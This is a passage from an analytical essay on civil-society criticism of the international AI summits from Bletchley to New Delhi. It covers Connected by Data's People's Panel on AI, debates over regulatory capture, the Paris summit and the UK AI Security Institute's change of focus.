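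Opponents of regulation also use the idea of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from technology may expose it to capture instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites this risk in arguing against a central government regulator, and notes that AI also threatens established interests such as lawyers, universities and media companies. On that view, a writers' union is another interested party. Tennison would be unlikely to dispute this, since she admires unions for negotiating. She wants to bring more of the affected groups into the decision, whereas these opponents of regulation would give the central regulator less to decide.

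### An alternative agenda

The day before the summit, Connected by Data asked people at the AI and Society Forum what they would have put on the agenda instead. Freeguard writes in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that the organisers started with 12 "governance challenges" from a parliamentary committee, ranging from bias and privacy to existential risk, and added the environment, democracy, people power and competition. Participants thought the list focused too much on things and too little on people, and suggested more topics, including hidden labour and "snake oil".

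The participants then voted for five themes: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. None came from the committee's list, so they passed over bias and privacy as well as existential risk. They seem to have cared more about who controls AI and who benefits than about any particular harm. The equity group wanted computing power to become a basic utility. The regulatory capture group imagined a headline about Britain persuading other countries to put people and the environment before shareholders in regulation. The democracy group wanted a treaty and a peaceful "NATO for AI".

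The exercise took 45 minutes, and the participants had chosen to attend a civil society event. The organisers had suggested two of the winning themes, people power and democracy. The results are a fair sample of what critics of the summit wanted, but they are not evidence of wider public opinion.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data had a separate project, the People's Panel on AI. The Sortition Foundation, which organises random selection for such panels, chose the members to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups, regions, levels of deprivation and familiarity with AI. The members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

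The panel had 11 members, although some accounts give 12. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, announced 12 in advance, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP), a project partner, also wrote of 12. But Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, thanked the members by name on the last day, listing 11, and the AI Fringe report names the same 11.

They met in London over four days during the week of the summit. They went to Fringe sessions, tried out AI tools, questioned scientists and watched recordings of the summit's closing session. On 2 November they discussed who should do what about AI with a panel that included an official from the technology department, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). Facilitators from Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public deliberation, ran the discussions. The members had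 to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, work out how the public might take part in future decisions, and make recommendations. On the Friday they presented seven:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A system of governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions, and with experts, civil society and industry supplying evidence.
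3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund.
5. A continuing national conversation, which would include keeping the panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through something like an aircraft's black box, which investigators could open when an AI system went wrong.

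The first of these fits poorly with Tennison's emphasis on local decisions. The members may have thought of an international body because they had spent the week following an international summit, and the list may not be in order of importance. Still, when Connected by Data let ordinary people choose freely, they asked for the global institution that Tennison considered hardest to make democratic, and they wanted citizens on it. At Bletchley, Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, had also drawn attention to calls for randomly selected citizens to join AI advisory bodies.

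The members also did not side with either camp on what AI safety should cover. In their review of the week, they said they would have liked to hear more about both current harms, particularly those from social media, and practical safety systems for "AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Giving the public more say would therefore not necessarily move policy away from catastrophic risk.

### Competence and influence

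The organisers of the panel of 11 accepted critics' objection that "no one group can speak for the entire public." Tennison answers that small groups allow depth, and that many of them together can provide breadth.

It is harder to rule out that the organisers influenced the result. The members spent much of their time at the Fringe, which existed to look beyond frontier safety, and the organisation that convened them had just coordinated a letter against the government's framing. Independent facilitators and a government speaker reduce this risk but do not remove it. Tennison and Davies reported that the members began the week mostly afraid of AI and became more hopeful, partly because they learned what it could not do. For example, they found that ChatGPT could not answer questions about that day's weather. Chatbots can now look this up online, so the example is no longer reassuring, and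 this change is a good argument for the panel's fifth recommendation.

Some people doubt that a panel of members of the public could judge technical danger. At an event about the panel, Connected by Data replied that this doubt often comes from "those who might have to give up some power", which may be true but does not answer it. Its better reply was that members of the public may not follow how programmers code an algorithm, but quickly grasp what it will do to daily life. One member, Janet, said the panel could always ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?" According to an article from the Social Science Research Council, public participation has already worked in highly technical global discussions and makes them more resistant to capture.

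The panel's second recommendation divides the work sensibly. Specialists would estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and citizens would help decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. As the members pointed out, jurors do something similar when they hear expert evidence. But in a trial each side can challenge the other's experts, and a public panel would need a similar safeguard before anyone relied on its verdict about a frontier model.

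Cost and speed are smaller problems. Connected by Data organised the panel in six weeks. It gave no figure for the cost, but said it was "relatively little" and a small share of the cost of the whole event. Davies and Tennison (2025) argued in *The Participatory Turn* that "a tiny fraction" of AI development budgets would pay for fast, large-scale public engagement.

The panel's main weakness is its influence. Two members opened a conference held by the industry body techUK that December. In January one of them spoke at a school's conference on AI in education, and some of the panel joined a Connected by Data workshop on technology in schools. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies (2023) could point to only one outside reference, an environmental charity's write-up of an event. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that members were still meeting online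 every month by February 2024, but that the organisers had committed time to support them only until the end of March. The Ada Lovelace Institute funded an independent evaluation. While the panel was still at work, the evaluator called it "highly ambitious" and praised its energy, which is encouraging about the process but could not yet be evidence of influence. Connected by Data used the finished evaluation in a policy briefing that urged the organisers of future summits to hold similar reviews and sponsors to pay for them.

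No government policy can be traced to the panel. Connected by Data conceded that this kind of review might not make members of the public decision-makers, only "voices and perspectives to influence the policymakers". Tennison campaigns for the public to have a powerful say, which is a good deal more than that. In 2025, Davies and Tennison wrote that the panel and similar efforts had "remained firmly on the margin".

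*Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives. The vast majority consulted people on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of work with American local governments. In his experience, they reliably collect the public's views and then do little with them, partly because they fear what listening would commit them to.

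Judith Townend heard something similar in Britain when she interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists for Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026). Most described a risk-averse culture in which officials feared public and media scrutiny of their work. Eight people are too few to show how common this is. But if they are right, better-designed panels will not be enough, because the obstacle is the officials who would have to act on the advice. Unions have an advantage because a strike is harder for employers to ignore than a report.

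### At the receiving end

By November 2026 Tennison was writing less about who takes part in decisions about AI and more about people who find AI in a conversation they thought was with a human. Her *AI and trust in relational public services* (Connected by Data, 2026) begins with her complaint to a conference that had listed her as a keynote speaker without asking her. The organisers replied politely and took responsibility, but she recognised the phrasing as AI's and stopped trusting them. She had minded less that a chatbot might be booking her eye appointment, because she only wanted to get a task done.

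Tennison wrote that most discussion of AI adoption concerns the person in control of the tool, such as a probation officer who uses it to take notes. She was interested in "the other side of the equation", in this example the prisoner. Many such tools run on general-purpose models, so even a discussion of frontier AI that left out everyday software would not exclude the people these tools affect.

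Tennison also cited studies finding that recipients rate AI-written messages as better than human ones and say they feel more heard, yet generally choose to receive a worse message from a person. An organisation that tested only message quality would pick the AI. It would have to ask recipients to learn which they preferred.

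## Whether the later summits answered the criticism

Governments held three more summits, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Tennison and the signatories of the open letter had complained about both what the Bletchley summit covered and who had a say in it. A later host could address one complaint without the other, for example by discussing unfair dismissal without inviting any workers.

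### Seoul

The South Korean summit continued to focus on frontier risk. Sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. More than two dozen governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*.

The agenda did widen a little. The UK announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. Tennison does not seem to have commented on Seoul herself, but her colleague Cantwell-Corn told Computer Weekly that the summit's main achievement was covering more known harms. He hoped the grants would lead to research on work, public services, people's ability to exercise their rights, and market concentration. That was optimistic, since the government's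 own examples were deepfakes and cyber attacks, and the grants were small compared with the £100 million it had given the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

Governments changed their language about who had a say more than their practice. Ten countries and the European Union affirmed "the importance of active multi-stakeholder collaboration" in the Seoul Declaration and promised to include a wide range of people in discussions about AI. This went further than the Bletchley Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. But Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the shortage of trade unions and civil society groups had "not necessarily been remedied", and that such groups had little contact with the leadership of the new national safety institutes.

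The AI Fringe also returned in June 2024, as a half-day event at the British Library. Resham Kotecha of the ODI said there that Bletchley had not done enough to include a wide range of voices, and that it was still up to outside organisations to bring people together. MCTD Cambridge's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) reports that Gina Neff, a Cambridge professor, called for more citizens to be involved. The critics were still asking for the wider participation they had called for in October 2023.

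Cantwell-Corn also gave a subtler account of regulatory capture than the open letter had. Technology companies pay for much academic research on AI and control the computing power it needs, so they influence what researchers study. Governments then hire experts trained in that environment, who tend to prefer technical tests of a model to studies of how people fare when an organisation uses it. This explains Bletchley better than the idea that companies dictated its decisions, but it is harder to test, because an official who agrees with the industry may have been persuaded by good evidence.

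He proposed that governments build expertise that does not depend on company money. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, largely agreed. She also saw some regulatory capture in the voluntary commitments, and pointed out that nobody would ask drug companies to write their own safety rules. Campaigners from the two camps wanted much the same thing on binding regulation, at least.

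### Paris

France called its event the AI Action Summit and shared the chair with India. A steering committee member from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, wrote that the French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the first two summits. The organisers divided the programme into five work streams: public services, the future of work, culture and innovation, trust, and global AI governance.

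On paper, the Paris summit came close to what the signatories of the open letter had wanted. According to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), sixty countries signed a declaration in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also said they wanted to avoid market concentration and encourage uses of AI that benefit labour markets. Several governments, charities and companies backed Current AI, a new foundation meant to steer AI towards the public interest.

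The UK and the United States refused to sign. The British government complained that there was too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Neither complaint concerned present harms. The American reasons are less clear. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. It also cites a report in the *Times* that American officials had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is right, they objected to mentioning both the most extreme frontier risk and a present harm.

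Leaders' speeches were mostly about growth. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said, "We have to cut red tape – and we will." President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. Soon afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, the EU dropped its planned AI liability directive, which would have helped people seek redress when AI systems infringed their rights. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, said people could still challenge harmful automated decisions by other routes, but the decision worried her "a lot". The directive would have been more useful than a paragraph in a declaration to someone in the EU with a complaint like Manjang's.

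Affected people had more of a say in the Paris summit than at Bletchley. Thousands of people contributed to an online consultation on the agenda. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, warned delegates that without worker representation AI could become "yet another engine of inequality", whereas no unions were on the Bletchley attendance list. The organisers also invited civil society bodies as official participants, including Creative Commons, which published *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025). But in Big Issue's *How do we stop AI becoming an 'engine of inequality'*, Tim Davies of Connected by Data, who was in Paris, said that industry "hugely outnumbers civil society at these events" and that corporate interests were driving the discussions.

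### What Connected by Data did in Paris

Connected by Data concentrated on events around the summit. It hosted an official side event with five partners, including Wikimedia France and The Future Society, on giving civil society a more meaningful role in global AI governance. It also helped found the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which met online and then in Paris on 8 February, two days before the summit.

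The symposium grew out of a 2024 project in which the campaign and the ISWE Foundation set out five ways to give the world's public a voice in AI regulation. That work exposed gaps in the evidence and a lack of contact between people in the field. The organisers expected 30 or 40 submissions and received about 120. More than 800 people registered for the two gatherings, though registrations tend to overstate interest, and the online event drew an audience of over 100. Speakers described how engineers designed AI tools with communities in Namibia and how Meta experimented with consulting its users. One of the three themes was resistance to AI. Volunteers organised the symposium for less than $5,000.

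Tennison was in Paris that weekend and commented on the summit in an essay she wrote with Davies afterwards. They argued that AI should not reshape public services and workplaces again "without a legitimate mandate and democratic oversight and control". They noted that few people openly oppose democratising AI, but that people often sideline public involvement, either by saying it would be too slow, complex or costly or by giving too much weight to technical expertise. The essay does not discuss catastrophic risk. Although the summit no longer focused on frontier AI, Tennison still objected to who was making the decisions about AI.

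Connected by Data concluded in its *Annual Report 2024–25* from the missing British and American signatures that the "big decisions about AI are out of (our) control". It thought people could still influence how schools, hospitals and employers adopt AI. This position fits Tennison's longstanding preference for local decisions, but it is also a retreat, since it leaves the development of frontier models to others.

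### The AI Security Institute

Three days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also announced a new team, working with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons technology committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

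The government stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). This is a clear change from 2023, when Sunak promised that the institute would examine social harms such as bias. Some press coverage went slightly further than the government's statement, reporting that the institute would no longer consider bias at all.

Ministers and officials played down the change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, Sunak's promise had never meant much, but the institute had done some work on bias, including its demonstration at Bletchley of class bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned".

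Catastrophic risk was treated differently here than in Paris. The institute kept its work on biological weapons, which the government presented as a matter of national security. It also covered some present harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers dropped bias, a kind of harm that reputable employers, lenders and public bodies can do with software they are entitled to use. Most of the open letter's examples were of that kind.

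### Two verdicts on Paris

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they called the summit a missed opportunity. They welcomed Current AI and the fact that international politics now addressed AI's environmental impact. But they thought leaders had accepted the technology companies' view that AI must keep getting bigger, with more money and lighter rules. They objected that large models consume huge amounts of water and energy, that people in precarious jobs help to train them, and that a handful of companies collect the benefits. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, one of the summit's main announcements, imposed no enforceable obligations.

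Ó hÉigeartaigh had the opposite priorities. He admired Bletchley for taking seriously the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence, and thought Paris had abandoned its work. Discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", he wrote for RUSI. People who wanted to discuss risk were now at the fringe, as those who wanted to discuss bias and work had been in 2023. Organisations presented security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and delegates discussed the new International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley, in a back room. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also describes talks on losing control of AI at side events.

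He found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too, rather than pushing catastrophe off the agenda. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* is less critical of the choice of topics and the range of participants, but argues that the summit overlooked corporate power and state surveillance. These critics broadly agree about what happened at the summit, even though they want different things from such meetings.

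Their agreement casts some doubt on the premise that catastrophic risk takes attention from present harms. If it did, present harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in catastrophic risk. They did gain a work stream and some sentences in a declaration, but in the same month people harmed by AI lost a proposed European liability law and the British institute's work on bias. Governments turned their attention mainly to investment and to keeping up with the United States and China.

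The timing of the Paris summit makes its results harder to interpret. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and scrapped Biden's rules on AI, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made other governments more anxious about falling behind. Efforts to address present harms might have gained more in a calmer year. Even so, it looks as though both present harms and frontier risk competed with economic growth for governments' attention, and that the two concerns sometimes did better together. For example, the British institute's remit included bias under the heading of safety, and ministers removed bias when they dropped that word.

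The other half of Tennison's argument held up better at the Paris summit. The subject had changed completely in 15 months, but heads of government and large companies were still the most influential participants. The new agenda did little for people left out of the discussions, as she would have predicted.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that adding extreme risks, inclusion and social harms to a summit about speeding up AI would produce confusion and weak results on all of them. He thought governments should pursue frontier safety through its own channels, partly because the United States was more likely to accept a narrow focus. Tennison might well disagree. He is probably right that a summit about everything achieves little. But the Bletchley organisers had relied on the same division of labour, and it protects people from present harms only if other institutions address those harms. After Paris,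 the EU and the British government were both doing less to address them.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South and by far the largest, with over 30,000 participants expected from more than 100 countries. IDRC, a Canadian development research agency, described it as a shift from principles of responsible AI towards "demonstrable impact". The organisers set up seven working groups, on themes that included human capital and "democratising AI resources", according to IT for Change, an Indian research organisation that took part in the consultations.

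The summit's focus on how people use AI seems to fit Tennison's view that most of the important decisions come at that stage, but promoting the use of AI is different from asking people whether they want it. In the Deccan Herald, Davies and Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, who co-chaired the second PAIRS symposium, welcomed the word "democratisation" on the agenda but objected to its meaning. They argued that if it means only more users and more markets, it treats people as consumers, when they should be citizens who can negotiate and refuse. "Participation without power is performance," they wrote. They thought India's own social audits, in which communities check how officials have carried out government schemes, were a better model.

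This time Connected by Data was inside the venue. The programme included its session on public attitudes to AI with the University of Sheffield and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2026). On 20 February, at the British pavilion, the Sheffield team played recordings of pupils from a Luton school talking about generative AI in education.

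Davies gave the organisation's verdict on the summit, and Tennison does not seem to have published her own. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies (2026) guessed that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1% of what delegates could have come across. This was one visitor's impression of a very large event, but he was looking for such testimony and so was more likely than most to find it. A few days earlier, he had heard more than 90 presentations at PAIRS about work with affected communities around the world. He concluded that researchers already know a good deal about what the public wants from AI, but that delegates find this knowledge "far too easy to simply miss or ignore".

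That explanation is more hopeful than the one Davies and Kapoor had given before the summit. Campaigners can show delegates evidence they have missed, but doing so will make little difference if governments and companies do not want to share power. Davies acknowledged that some people in the field have an incentive to dismiss public views, but he thought campaigners were at least partly responsible for making those views easier to find. He proposed a global case book of public engagement, a large stand at the next big AI conference, and a place there for members of the public to meet delegates.

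### A stand in Geneva

Connected by Data and its partners began with a stand at AI for Good, a UN technology event in Geneva that drew over 12,000 people in July 2026. AI for Good is separate from the summits that began at Bletchley, but governments were holding the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside it. The partners wanted governments to add a "citizens' track" to the Dialogue, and had compiled a case book of existing public engagement to support the idea. They had about eight weeks to prepare.

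Emily Macaulay, who runs the campaign's operations, described the team's experience in Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026). The team spoke to a wide range of people who would never have sought out a side event on participation, and the group discussions at the stand went well. They collected names for a mailing list and had a handful of conversations that might lead to something. But the people they most wanted to reach, national representatives and others with power in the UN process, came past only occasionally. Most visitors were selling AI products, looking for jobs in AI or working for charities.

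The message was also hard to get across. Some visitors took "voice" to mean the technical production of sound. A few thought that a "citizens' track" was an AI tool the team was trying to sell to governments for tracking people's citizenship status.

Macaulay hoped the lessons would help anyone planning something similar at the next global AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027. Connected by Data is due to close that year. Tennison wrote on its website in March 2026 that she was exploring whether the organisation's legal entity could survive in some form to give PAIRS an administrative home.
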